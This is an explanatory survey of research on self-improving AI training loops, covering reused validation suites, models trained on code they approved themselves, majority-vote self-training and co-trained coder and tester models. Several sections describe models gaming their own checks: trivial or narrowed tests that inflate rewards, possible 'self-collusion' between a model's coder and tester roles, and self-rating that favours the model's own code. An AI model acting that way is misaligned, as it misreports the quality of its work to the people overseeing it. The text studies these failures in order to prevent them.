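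Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* that even a bare accept or reject carries information, which they measure by counting the possible histories of replies. Before SEAL's tenth proposal, the agent has received nine replies, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible histories. If each reply were a score with 100 possible values, there would be 100⁹, or a billion billion. Each history can lead to a different proposal, so more histories give the agent more chances to arrive at one that fits the suite by luck. This may be why revealing SEAL's audit scores seemed to do harm.

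Within any single history, the suite has no further influence on what the agent proposes, so an ordinary statistical test is valid for that history. The REUSE method relies on this. It sets a total chance of error for the whole run, such as 5%, and divides it among all the comparisons that could arise in any history. The agent therefore has to produce stronger evidence as the number of possible histories grows.

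For pass/fail tests, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is roughly

√(2dL / n)

where n is the number of cases, d is the share of cases on which candidate and incumbent differ, and L is ln(2/δ), with δ now standing for the comparison's share of the total error. Suppose the suite has 200 cases, the two policies differ on 20% of them, and the agent makes one proposal per round. In the first round REUSE can detect an improvement of about 10 percentage points. By the tenth round, after two acceptances, it needs about 17.

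Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that classifies types of forest cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes. The table shows the results of 30 runs with a reused suite of 2,000 cases. A false acceptance is an accepted change that did not improve the program on 50,000 separate cases.

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted (approx.) | False | Final improvement (points) |
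|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest scorer if it beats the incumbent | 390 | 75 | 7.04 |
| Apply a separate statistical test to each candidate | 190 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Split the allowed error equally over all comparisons | 40 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 95 | 0 | 7.02 |

The simplest rule accepted many useless or harmful changes but ended as high as REUSE. The reused suite overstated its final improvement by only 0.43 points, so leakage did little damage to the result here. The experiment also doesn't show that counting histories prevents false acceptances, because the equal split ignores histories and had no false acceptances either. REUSE did better than the equal split because it found more of the real improvements.

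Leakage and luck caused more trouble with a smaller suite. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026), agents revised their own prompts, memory and workflow for 30 rounds, with 200 reused validation cases. Under a rule that accepted any change with a higher score, 45.59% of accepted changes brought no improvement on separate test cases. The paper's own acceptance rule, TRUST, reduced that share to 2.78%.

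TRUST and SEAL both allow for a small loss, but SEAL accepts a candidate unless the audit shows a loss larger than the slack, while TRUST rejects a candidate unless there is strong evidence that its true loss is smaller than the tolerance. TRUST also corrects for cases it has used before. With one model on one benchmark, turning off that correction raised the share of non-improving acceptances from 10% to 23%, though each figure comes from only five runs.

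TRUST's extra caution made it reject more real improvements. Averaged over the six combinations of model and benchmark, it accepted about 14% of them, compared with 51% for the simple rule. The final gains were still close, at 24.8 points for TRUST and 23.6 for the simple rule. TRUST had a clearer advantage in avoiding setbacks. The largest fall during a run averaged 0.05 points with TRUST and 5.0 with the simple rule. Of two stricter gates in the same study, one never accepted a change and the other accepted only three across all its runs.

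Another precaution is to keep some cases out of the decisions about which edits to keep. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system that writes checks for agents' work, splits its tasks into three sets before the loop begins. The system runs each edit on the first two sets and keeps it only if agreement with official labels improves on the second. It kept an edit in only 4 of 32 rounds. The system doesn't use the third set to choose edits, so that set can show whether repeated selection has inflated the scores. Guo and colleagues kept their final evaluation separate from the audit for the same reason. Otherwise, they would have recorded the fall from 17.6 to 13.8 as an improvement.

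Replacing the suite from time to time would limit both ageing and leakage, and Sun and colleagues suggest it as future work. But scores on the old and new suites are not comparable, which is the same problem that self-written tests create in every round. Whoever replaces the suite therefore has to run the incumbent on the new cases before using them to judge the next candidate.

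## Models trained on code and answers they approved themselves

The Atari agents kept their policies in ordinary files, so SEAL could undo a bad edit by restoring the previous version. Developers can also improve a policy by *fine-tuning* a model, or continuing to train its weights on new examples. If the model both writes those examples and chooses which ones to train on, its choices influence what the next version imitates. If it approves a mistake, training spreads that mistake across billions of weights, so reviewers can't find it in a diff.

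### Write, select, train, repeat

In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) put four code models through such a loop, ranging in size from SantaCoder (1.1 billion parameters) to Code Llama (7 billion). In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs for a fixed pool of prompts, a gate selected 5,000 of the programs, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those. The fine-tuned model then wrote the programs for the next round. They were concerned about public repositories, where AI-written code can become training data for later models and AI tools increasingly review the code too.

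They compared five ways of selecting the programs:

- With no gate, the model learned from everything it wrote.
- The compilation gate kept any program that Python could compile.
- The quality gate kept programs that were at least 50 tokens long and not too repetitive.
- The perplexity gate kept the quarter of 20,000 programs that the model itself found most predictable. *Perplexity* measures how surprising a text is to a model.
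- The self-rating gate also kept a quarter of 20,000 programs. The model judged each program, and the gate ranked them by how much more probable the model made the verdict "good" than "bad".

The compilation and quality gates are outside gates, because their rules stay the same when the model changes. The other two are self-gates. Song and colleagues call the outside gates "Human gates", although no person reviewed the code.

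The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved after five rounds. The first number in each cell is for HumanEval+ and the second is for MBPP+. Both are sets of Python problems with tests from outside the loop.

| Model | Start | No gate | Compilation | Quality | Perplexity | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 6.1 / 6.9 | 6.1 / 3.2 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
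| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 8.5 / 7.4 | 9.1 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 11.4 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 8.5 / 9.8 | 8.5 / 10.1 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 11.0 / 13.2 | 13.4 / 17.5 | 15.9 / 14.8 |
| Average | 27.6 / 43.9 | 8.8 / 12.2 | 10.8 / 8.1 | 8.7 / 9.9 | 9.1 / 10.5 | 12.7 / 8.6 |

Every model ended far below its starting score on both benchmarks, whichever gate it used. On LiveCodeBench, the harder set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 23.8% to 0.8% or less with every gate.

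Song and colleagues conclude that models collapse fastest with no gate and that outside gates slow the decline. This holds for some pairs in the table, such as Qwen2.5-Coder with and without the compilation gate, but not for the averages. The ungated models had the highest average on both benchmarks after the first round and on MBPP+ after the fifth. The self-rating gate, which the paper presents as the clearest failure, gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models.

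Many of these differences could be luck. HumanEval+ has 164 problems, so a score near 10% has a standard error of about 2.3 points, even before counting differences between training runs. The paper's robustness table repeats figures from the same runs. The self-gates also discarded three programs in four, while an execution filter in a related experiment discarded only about one in ten. If self-rating did help, the stricter selection may be why.

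The overall decline is too large to be luck, but its cause is less certain. In the ungated runs, more than half of the average decline came in the first round, before errors could build up over several rounds, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused much of it. Fine-tuning the same models on 5,000 human-written programs, with the same settings, would show how much of the decline comes from training on their own code.

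### What a gate does to the training data

Song and colleagues describe a gate as a way of reweighting the model's output. Let p(c | x) be the probability that the model writes program c for task x, and let r(x, c) be the probability that the gate accepts it. Among the accepted programs, the share of c is

q(c | x) = p(c | x) × r(x, c) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the gate's overall acceptance rate for that task, found by adding up p × r over all the programs the model might write. Now suppose the gate accepts everything the model writes for a task with the same probability, κ. Then Z(x) is also κ, the two cancel, and q equals p. The model trains on the same mixture of programs as it would with no gate.

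Two kinds of program are enough to see how this works. Suppose 40% of a model's programs are correct and 60% are wrong.

| Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | Correct share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 40% |
| 25% | 25% | 40% |
| 30% | 90% | 18% |

In the first row, the gate accepts 36 correct programs and 18 wrong ones out of every 100, so two thirds of the training data is correct. The gates in the second and third rows leave the proportion of correct programs unchanged, even though one approves nearly everything and the other rejects three programs in four. The last row shows the effect a shared mistaken assumption can have. A model that mistakenly applies a shipping charge to orders of exactly 50 will tend to approve programs that do the same, and training on the programs it selects is then worse than training on all of them.

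Each pass through the gate multiplies the odds that a program is correct by the ratio of the acceptance rate for correct programs to the rate for incorrect ones. In the first row this ratio is 3, so the odds go from 2:3 to 2:1.

If training reproduced the accepted mixture perfectly, any gate with a ratio above 1 would improve the model in every round. But training on a model's own output can also lose rare patterns. A pattern that appears in one program out of 10,000 has about a 61% chance of being absent from a sample of 5,000, and if it is absent, the next model has no examples of it to learn from. Song and colleagues also give a simplified model in which output becomes less varied over rounds, though it assumes that some kinds of variation shrink faster than others.

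To see how such losses interact with a gate, suppose that each round of training turns a fifth of the correct programs into wrong ones. A model that starts with 40% correct programs would reach these levels after five rounds:

- 13% with no gate
- 24% with a gate whose ratio is 1.2
- 69% with a gate whose ratio is 3

If the loss is one fifth, the ratio must exceed 1.25 to keep the share of correct programs from shrinking towards zero. A weak outside gate can therefore slow a decline without stopping it.

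### Why compilation is a weak oracle

A compilation gate accepts essentially all correct programs, so its ratio depends on how many wrong ones it rejects. If 83% of the wrong programs compile, the ratio is only 1.2. In the shop example, the faulty rule "greater than 50" and the correct rule "50 or more" both compile, so for that mistake the ratio is exactly 1 and the gate doesn't help choose between them. The same cancellation occurs in the formula whenever a gate accepts two kinds of program at the same rate, even if the model isn't its own judge.

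Compiling a Python program mainly checks its syntax without running it, so it can't show that the program works. Song and colleagues ran samples of 500 programs. With no gate, the share that either ran without error or stopped because of an import error fell from 55% in round 1 to 35% in round 5. With the compilation gate, it was 88% in round 1 and 89% in round 10.

The gate clearly reduced some kinds of error, but most of the programs it appeared to save had failed on an import. Only 12.0% of the gated model's programs ran without error in round 1, and 11.4% in round 10. An import error doesn't prove that a program is wrong, since the test machine may lack a library, and a program that runs without error may still give wrong answers.

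The researchers also replaced 250 of the 5,000 training programs with fresh, verified code, which did not help. The final score was 25% of the starting score with execution filtering alone, 18% with filtering and fresh code, and 36% with no filter. In another test, they randomly reversed some of an outside gate's decisions. The model retained 23% of its HumanEval score when they reversed none, 4% when they reversed one in 20, and 26% when they reversed one in five. This irregular pattern suggests that results varied widely between runs, so these experiments don't establish whether fresh code is useless.

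None of the five conditions kept only programs that gave correct outputs on a good set of tests. The study therefore shows that weak outside checks failed in this setup. It doesn't show that a strong outside check would have been enough, although the paper concludes that stable training requires outside verification.

Self-review can work if the model judges programs much as a good outside reviewer would. Song and colleagues prove this for a model whose acceptance probabilities never differ from such a reviewer's by more than ε. If the reviewer would accept at least a share z of the model's programs, then the share of any kind of program differs by at most ε/z between the model's selection and the reviewer's. The same reviewing errors can therefore do more damage to a weaker model, because a smaller share of its programs is acceptable.

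### Acceptance that rose while correctness fell

According to the paper's abstract, the self-rating gate became a "rubber stamp", with acceptance scores rising while correctness fell. The gate always keeps a quarter of the programs, though, so its pass rate in the paper's tables is 25% in every round. The model's average rating of its own code may have risen, but the gate did not accept a larger share of it.

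A rise in pass rate does appear for the perplexity gate. It is clearest for SantaCoder.

| Round | Pass rate | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 20.1% | 7.3% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 22.0% | 7.3% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 7.3% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 23.5% | 6.1% | 3.2% |

The share of programs that passed rose by about two fifths, while the model lost more than three quarters of its remaining score on MBPP+. Judged by the pass rate alone, the model would have seemed to be improving.

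The other models' results are less consistent. Qwen2.5-Coder's pass rate rose by a similar amount, but its HumanEval+ score halved while its MBPP+ score rose from 4.5% to 10.1%. StarCoder2's pass rate hardly changed, but its MBPP+ score halved. It is also unclear what the rising pass rate measures, because a rule that keeps the most predictable quarter should pass 25% every time. The lower figures must reflect some additional step.

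A pass rate would be poor evidence anyway, as the two useless gates in the worked example show. A better check is to run outside tests on a sample of everything the model wrote, then compare how often the gate accepts correct programs and wrong ones. If those two rates converge, the gate is getting worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, even if the overall pass rate stays at 25%.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rate the same code more favourably when it appears as their own earlier turn in a conversation. As a result, the chance of a working patch outscoring a broken one fell from 99% to 92%. Merely telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect.

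### The majority answer as the reference

Code can at least be run, but a maths question invented by a model may have no answer key. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the model supply the key by majority vote. The method starts with two copies of the same model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them.

1. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the reference.
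2. The Challenger trains to write questions that divide the Solver. If a share s of the ten answers matches the reference, the Challenger's reward is 1 − 2|s − ½|, minus a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when five answers match and zero when all ten do.
3. The trained Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those where between three and seven of the Solver's ten answers match the reference.
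4. The Solver trains on these questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the reference and 0 for any other.

The cycle then repeats. The oracle in this loop is the policy itself, consulted ten times.

Training on voted answers works at first. Three iterations raised the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on outside maths benchmarks by 6.49 points. A vote can be more accurate than a single answer, so training on it teaches the model to give its best answer more consistently.

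The vote helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. The next table shows the vote's effect on an invented question with two possible answers, assuming the ten attempts are independent and a coin toss breaks ties.

| Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 98% |
| 60% | 73% |
| 40% | 27% |

The Challenger is rewarded for moving the Solver away from the first row. As it finds harder questions, more of them can fall in the last row, where the Solver's weakness produces a confident but wrong vote. Training then rewards the wrong answer and gives no reward for the right one.

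The filter offers some protection by dropping questions for which fewer than three answers match the reference, since the question may be ambiguous or the reference unreliable. Without the filter, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 1.7 points lower on maths and 4.5 points lower on general reasoning. But the filter also drops questions on which the Solver is nearly unanimous. If the Solver misread the shipping rule every time, all ten answers would include a shipping charge for an order of 50. The system would then discard the question as too easy, so the loop would neither reinforce nor correct the mistake.

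With R-Zero, performance on maths improved at first and later declined at every model size tested. The decline began later in larger models. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first iteration, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved for three iterations before its performance fell sharply.

Wrong reference answers are one likely cause of the falling score, but there are other possible causes. The questions may also become less varied, and repeated training on a model's own output may harm the model even when the answers are right. Researchers could separate these causes by training two copies of the Solver on the same generated questions, one with the majority answers and the other with checked answers. If only the first copy's score fell, errors in the majority answers would have caused the decline.

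### Other sources of answers

*Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a model that sets and solves its own coding tasks, with a Python interpreter instead of a vote to check the results. The interpreter doesn't pick up the model's mistakes as the model changes. But it can only establish what a program does, so it could confirm that the shop's faulty policy charges for an order of 50 but not that the charge is wrong.

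Absolute Zero's better oracle did not guarantee better results in the short run. Huang, Yu and colleagues compared it with R-Zero on four models, and R-Zero had the higher average maths score on all four. But maths benchmarks put Absolute Zero at a disadvantage because it trains on code. On general reasoning, Absolute Zero scored higher with one of the four models, with 16.0 to R-Zero's 11.1. These R-Zero scores come from only 45 training steps, so they don't show which method would hold up better over many iterations.

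*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) presents R-Few, which keeps R-Zero's Challenger and Solver but gives the Challenger human-written examples to follow. The Solver then trains on human-written and generated questions of medium difficulty. The human examples can keep the generated questions closer to real tasks, but they don't ensure that the majority answer to a new question is correct.

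Researchers have since extended this kind of training to games, agents and long documents, as *LongZero* (2026) describes. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the challenger and solver, an approach related to rewarding a separate tester.

Reports differ on how long the gains last. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, found little or no improvement after the second iteration. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models that interpret images, found that average accuracy had reached 56.6% after five iterations and was still rising. The two systems do different tasks and obtain their reference answers in different ways, so comparing them can't show which method produces the longest-lasting gains.

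*RemoteZero* (2026) gives the most direct evidence that improvement can slow for reasons other than the model's own judgement. It trains a model to answer questions about satellite and aerial images without labelled examples. Accuracy on a labelled test set rose from 63.19% after the first round to 71.29% after the sixth, but the gains shrank towards the end. When the researchers doubled the accumulated training data for each new version, the verifier's score and the test accuracy kept rising. They attribute the earlier slowdown mainly to the limited variety of the data.

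## Training a coder and a tester together

R-Zero rewards the Challenger most for questions that the Solver answers inconsistently, but it treats the Solver's own majority answer as correct. Difficult questions are more useful when the answers come from another source, as they did in an experiment that the computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis published in 1990.

Hillis wanted to evolve *sorting networks*, which are fixed series of comparisons that each look at two positions in a list and swap the values if they are in the wrong order. He sought a network that could sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. The best human design used 60. Hillis scored a large population of networks on sample inputs and bred new networks from the best, and the best network this produced used 65 comparisons. He then let the inputs evolve too, favouring those that the networks failed to sort, and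 the best network used 61.

Once most networks can sort most inputs, an ordinary sample of inputs no longer distinguishes a good network from a nearly good one. Inputs selected because networks fail to sort them keep exposing the remaining faults. But Hillis kept the oracle fixed, so the inputs could not change what counted as a sorted list.

A model that writes software tests usually chooses both the inputs and the expected answers. If it is rewarded only for making programs fail, it can write a test that expects free shipping on an order of 10, which every correct program will fail. It can also keep testing an easy case, such as an order of 200, if it is rewarded only for tests that programs pass. A reward that avoids both problems needs outside evidence of what is correct.

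### CURE

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes CURE, a method that trains one model both to write programs and to test them. Each training problem comes with some *ground-truth tests*, whose answers the method treats as correct.

1. The model reads the problem and writes 16 programs and 16 tests. It does not see the programs when it writes the tests.
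2. The system runs every program on every generated test and every ground-truth test.
3. Each program earns one point for each ground-truth test it passes.
4. A program that passes all the ground-truth tests counts as correct, and any other program counts as wrong.
5. Each generated test earns a reward based on which correct and wrong programs pass it.
6. The model trains on both sets of rewards.

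The generated tests don't affect the programs' rewards, so the model can't raise its coding reward by writing easier tests. This is a major difference from the Atari agents, whose policies could survive by passing tests the agents had written.

The paper describes CURE as working without ground-truth code, meaning that it needs no correct program for each problem. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, points out that CURE still needs a reference. The ground-truth tests determine which programs count as correct, and the tester's reward depends on that result.

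In step 5, a generated test that all the correct programs pass earns one point for every wrong program that fails it. A test that even one correct program fails loses one point for every wrong program that passes it. Suppose 10 of the 16 programs for the shop are correct and the other 6 charge for shipping on an order of exactly 50. The table compares CURE's reward with a simpler one that gives 1 point if all the correct programs pass and 0 otherwise.

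| Generated test | Correct programs passing | Wrong programs passing | CURE's reward | Simple reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ships free | 10 | 0 | +6 | 1 |
| 200 ships free | 10 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 50 pays | 0 | 6 | −6 | 0 |
| 200 pays | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simple reward gives the same score to the useful test at 50 and the trivial test at 200. The model is less likely to get the trivial test's expected answer wrong, so training on the simple reward pushes it towards easy inputs, which is test narrowing. CURE's reward gives a higher score to the test that exposes the wrong programs and the largest penalty to the test that shares their mistake.

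Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with each reward. With the simple reward, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time and wrong tests 14.7% of the time. With CURE's reward, these rates were 36.5% and 9.1%. The simple reward produced weaker tests, as expected, but most wrong programs still failed them.

CURE's reward is only as good as the ground-truth tests. If those tests omit an order of 50, all 16 programs in the example count as correct. The test that expects free shipping at 50 then fails six of them and can't earn a positive reward. The reward also gives poor guidance on very hard problems, because if none of the 16 programs is correct, the batch can't show which generated tests are valid.

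### When generated tests favour correct code

After training, the model can use its own tests to choose among its programs. It writes several programs and several tests, and selects the program that passes the most tests. Whether this works depends on three numbers:

- p is the share of generated tests that are correct.
- a is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- b is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

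Suppose a correct program and a wrong program both run on the same randomly chosen test. If the test is correct, the correct program passes, and the wrong program fails with probability 1 − a. The correct program therefore gains a point on the wrong one with probability p(1 − a). If the test is wrong, the correct program fails, and the wrong program passes with probability b. The wrong program gains a point with probability (1 − p)b. In all other cases, the two programs tie.

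The correct program's average lead per test is the difference between these probabilities. More tests favour correct code if

p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b > 0

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove this condition and derive CURE's test reward from an estimate of its left-hand side. As the number of tests grows, the chance of choosing the correct program approaches 1 if the lead is positive and 0 if it is negative.

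Suppose 60% of tests are correct and wrong programs pass half of the correct ones. If b is 0.2, the average lead is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.2 = +0.22. If the tests and the wrong programs usually share mistakes, so that b is 0.9, the average lead is 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06. The next table gives the approximate chance that each program is ahead, assuming independent tests. The remaining cases are ties.

| Number of tests | Correct ahead, b = 0.2 | Wrong ahead, b = 0.2 | Correct ahead, b = 0.9 | Wrong ahead, b = 0.9 |
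|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 8% | 30% | 36% |
| 16 | 91% | 4% | 33% | 56% |
| 160 | Over 99% | Under 1% | 16% | 81% |

With b at 0.9, going from 16 tests to 160 makes the choice worse, even though most of the tests are correct.

Rearranging the condition gives the share of correct tests needed:

p > b / (1 − a + b)

The threshold is about 13% at the rates measured with CURE's reward and about 20% at those measured with the simple reward. Tests can therefore be useful even when most are wrong, as long as wrong tests and wrong programs rarely agree. Before training, only 20.7% of the 14-billion-parameter model's tests for a set of CodeForces competition problems were correct. Using these tests to choose programs still raised accuracy from 7.3% to 12.5%.

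A wrong test favours a wrong program only if both have the same wrong output, which is less likely on competition problems because they often have many possible outputs. Wang, Yang and colleagues warn that selection can fail when tests are inaccurate, the problem is ambiguous or there are only two possible outputs. The shop's rule has only two outputs, so a wrong test and a wrong program must have the same output at an order of 50, and b is 1 there.

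The proof also assumes independent tests, which is unrealistic when one model writes them all. Suppose the model reads 60% of tasks correctly and writes only correct tests for them, but misreads the other 40% and writes only wrong tests. Averaged over all tasks, p is still 0.6, and with a at 0.5 and b at 0.2 the lead is still +0.22. But on the misread tasks the lead is −0.2, so adding tests there makes the wrong program more likely to win. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o's test errors cluster on the same problems, which suggests that this example is more realistic than independent tests. The condition therefore has to hold for each task, not just on average.

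### What CURE improved

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 competition problems. The table shows the larger model's percentages before and after training. The last column gives the accuracy of the program chosen from 16 candidates using 16 generated tests.

| Benchmark | Correct tests | Correct programs | Chosen program correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 27.8 → 73.3 | 36.4 → 47.5 | 51.7 → 60.2 |
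| MBPP | 72.8 → 91.6 | 76.3 → 78.5 | 83.2 → 88.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.7 → 81.4 | 33.5 → 40.5 | 45.1 → 50.5 |
| CodeContests | 43.8 → 86.0 | 25.6 → 32.1 | 33.4 → 44.4 |
| CodeForces | 20.7 → 82.3 | 7.3 → 12.1 | 12.5 → 25.9 |

On average across both models and all five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points, the share of correct programs by 5.3 points, and the accuracy of the chosen program by 9.0 points.

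Training made the tests much more accurate, but their usefulness for choosing programs didn't improve as much. Before training, using the larger model's tests to choose a program raised accuracy by an average of 9.4 points over generating a single program. After training, the average gain was 11.7 points, but the gains on LiveBench and LiveCodeBench were smaller than before. This may be partly because better programs leave less room for selection to help. The model may also have learned to choose inputs whose answers it could work out easily. Its prompt included an instruction to redesign the input if it was unsure of the output, which makes tests more accurate but can make them narrower.

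An experiment with a different coder is better evidence that the tests improved. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the programs, replacing its own tests with tests from a 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE raised the accuracy of the chosen program by an average of 5.5 points.

The researchers also used that small model's tests, instead of ground-truth tests, to train the 14-billion-parameter model, and the gains after 150 steps were similar. However, the small model had already learned to write tests with the help of ground-truth tests. The researchers leave the harder case, CURE with no labelled data, to future work. In a related result from *ATGen* (2025), a coder trained on rewards from an adversarially trained tester outperformed coders trained with two other testers.

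### A reference program instead of reference tests

*Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and Lee, 2025) trains two separate models, a coder and a tester, with a method called UTRL. UTRL needs a correct reference program for each problem, but no ground-truth tests. A generated test is valid if the reference program passes it.

The tester's reward is a weighted average of two parts. The *discrimination reward* is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one valid test. If the coder writes six programs and four fail a valid test, this part is 4/6, or about 0.67. Invalid tests don't count, so a test that wrongly requires free shipping on an order of 10 can't raise this part of the reward.

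The *validity reward* is

number of valid tests / max(number of tests, τ)

where τ is the smallest number of tests the researchers want in a suite. Without τ, a suite with one trivial test would score 1/1, the highest possible validity. If τ is 10, the same suite scores 0.1. This prevents the tester from earning a high validity reward by writing almost nothing, but ten trivial tests would still score 1. The discrimination reward has to make the tests challenging.

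The two models take turns training. The coder's reward is the share of valid tests it passes, so unlike in CURE, it learns directly from the generated tests. As the coder improves, the tester has to find subtler faults to keep its discrimination reward.

Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B this way and evaluated it on competition problems. Using its tests to choose among several programs raised accuracy 3.1 times as much as using the untrained model's tests. The trained model's tests were also better than GPT-4.1's, and the coder did about as well as one trained on ground-truth tests. These results support adversarial training with a reliable reference program, but they don't show what would happen if the coder's own best program became the reference.

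### Can one model collude with itself?

Testers in CURE and UTRL write tests without seeing the program. A tester that sees the program could target its weaknesses, but Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, warn that this would allow "self-collusion" if one model played both roles. The model could write trivial tests for its own code, and the reward for passing them would offset the penalty for weak testing.

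A simplified version of their reward shows where the incentive comes from. Let P be the share of tests the program passes and V the share of tests that are valid. The coder earns P, and the tester earns αV + (1 − α)(1 − P), where α is the weight on validity. The sum is

(1 − α) + αV + αP

For any α above zero, this total is highest when all the tests are valid and the program passes every one. If α is 0.5 and all the tests are valid, the total is 1.5 when the program always passes and 1.25 when it fails half the time.

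However, this matters only if training also rewards the tests for the coder's success. CURE and Code-A1 reward programs and tests separately, so an easy test gets no direct reward when the coder passes it. *Code-A1* argues that collusion is a risk but doesn't measure it. Its single-model baseline never sees the code when writing tests, so comparing against it doesn't show whether collusion would still occur.

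Code-A1 avoids the risk by training the coder and tester as separate models and showing the program only to the tester. A correct reference program checks the tests and replaces any wrong expected answers. The table gives average accuracy on three coding benchmarks for each training method.

| Model size | Before training | Dataset's own tests | One model, code hidden | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
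| 1.5 billion | 51.21 | 56.23 | 55.88 | 56.95 |
| 3 billion | 60.84 | 65.14 | 64.67 | 66.15 |
| 7 billion | 68.35 | 70.37 | 70.39 | 70.72 |

Code-A1 had the best average at every size, but its advantage over the single model was at most 1.5 points and shrank to 0.3 with the largest model.

Hiding the program from Code-A1's tester lowered the smallest model's average from 56.95 to 55.00. The tester can use faulty code to choose revealing inputs without passing on the code's mistakes, because a reference program corrects the expected answers. This explains the apparent conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that faulty code leads models to write misguided tests. The correction was necessary because, even after training, only about 37% of the largest tester's tests were correct on a separate benchmark.

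In another variant, the tester chose only the inputs and the reference program supplied all the answers, much as in Hillis's experiment. The coder's average was 56.59, almost the same as with the full method. But the tester became much worse at writing complete tests because it no longer practised predicting answers.

The tester's reward mattered even with separate models. When Wang, Yan and colleagues rewarded the tester only for validity, it settled on trivial tests, which inflated the coder's rewards. When they rewarded it only for difficulty, training became unstable. Weighting the two equally gave the best results. A tester can therefore write tests that favor a coder without any collusion, because its reward doesn't depend on finding faults.

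Code-A1 also keeps a "Mistake Book" of tests that the coder has failed, and removes a test once the coder has passed it often enough. Half the coder's reward comes from these old tests when there are any, so this coder, unlike the Atari agents, could not improve its reward by forgetting an old failure. Without the book, the average fell to 55.78.

A reference program can catch bugs that fixed tests miss, as one problem in the paper shows. The task was to find all distinct sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program passed all the dataset's tests but sometimes returned the same set more than once. After training, the tester wrote lists with many repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1, which exposed the bug. If CURE had used those dataset tests as ground truth, it would have counted the faulty program as correct and given no positive reward to a test that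 caught the bug.

### When a policy and its skills fit each other too well

*Evolving Together, Failing Apart* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) studies what happens when a policy trains with a partner that keeps changing to suit it. The partner is a library of skills rather than a set of tests. A *skill* is written advice that an agent reads before acting, such as a procedure for finding an object in a house. The agent collects skills in the library, and the policy and library change together during training.

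The methods Feng and colleagues studied favour changes to the library that help the current policy, which they call *cooperative acceptance*. In an idealised version, the agent keeps whichever candidate library gives the current policy the highest score. No other candidate can improve that policy's score, and some will probably lower it. This follows from choosing the maximum, so it can't show how large the losses would be.

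To measure the losses, the researchers froze the final policy from each of four training methods in six settings. They then used GPT-4o to reword the skills without changing their meaning, make them incomplete, or replace their advice with misleading advice. The table shows success rates with the original library, with the most damaging of the three kinds of rewrite, and with no library.

| Method and benchmark | Original | Worst rewrite | No library |
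|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRL, ALFWorld | 88.8% | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| SkillRL, WebShop | 52.4% | 47.4% | 45.9% |
| ReSkill, ScienceWorld | 50.3% | 39.4% | 34.2% |
| ReSkill, ALFWorld | 76.9% | 64.3% | 63.3% |
| Evolving-RL, Mind2Web | 25.2% | 20.3% | 15.8% |
| ARISE, AMC23 | 87.4% | 80.9% | 75.3% |

The losses ranged from about 5 to 13 percentage points, or 52% to 93% of the library's benefit. In three settings, rewording caused the largest losses, although it was meant to preserve the advice. It changed the outcome of 13% to 23% of tasks, compared with 6% to 8% when the researchers reran the original library. The policies seem to have learned to rely on the exact wording of their skills.

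In five of the six settings, at least one kind of rewrite became significantly more damaging as training continued. This fits co-adaptation, but a policy trained with a fixed library might also come to depend on the library's wording. Training that policy for comparison would show how much of the fragility comes from changing the policy and library together. Taking the worst of three results also slightly exaggerates the loss, since one result may be low by chance.

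A loop that keeps new tests because the current policy passes them also uses cooperative acceptance. The effect could be worse with tests, because self-written tests also produce the score, whereas the success rates in the skill study came from outside benchmarks. But we can't infer the size of the losses with tests from the losses with skills.

Feng and colleagues also prove a reverse result for *adversarial acceptance*, which keeps the candidate library that gives the current policy its lowest score. No other candidate gives a lower score, so any training that raises this score also raises the policy's worst case. Like the cooperative result, this assumes a complete search of the candidates.

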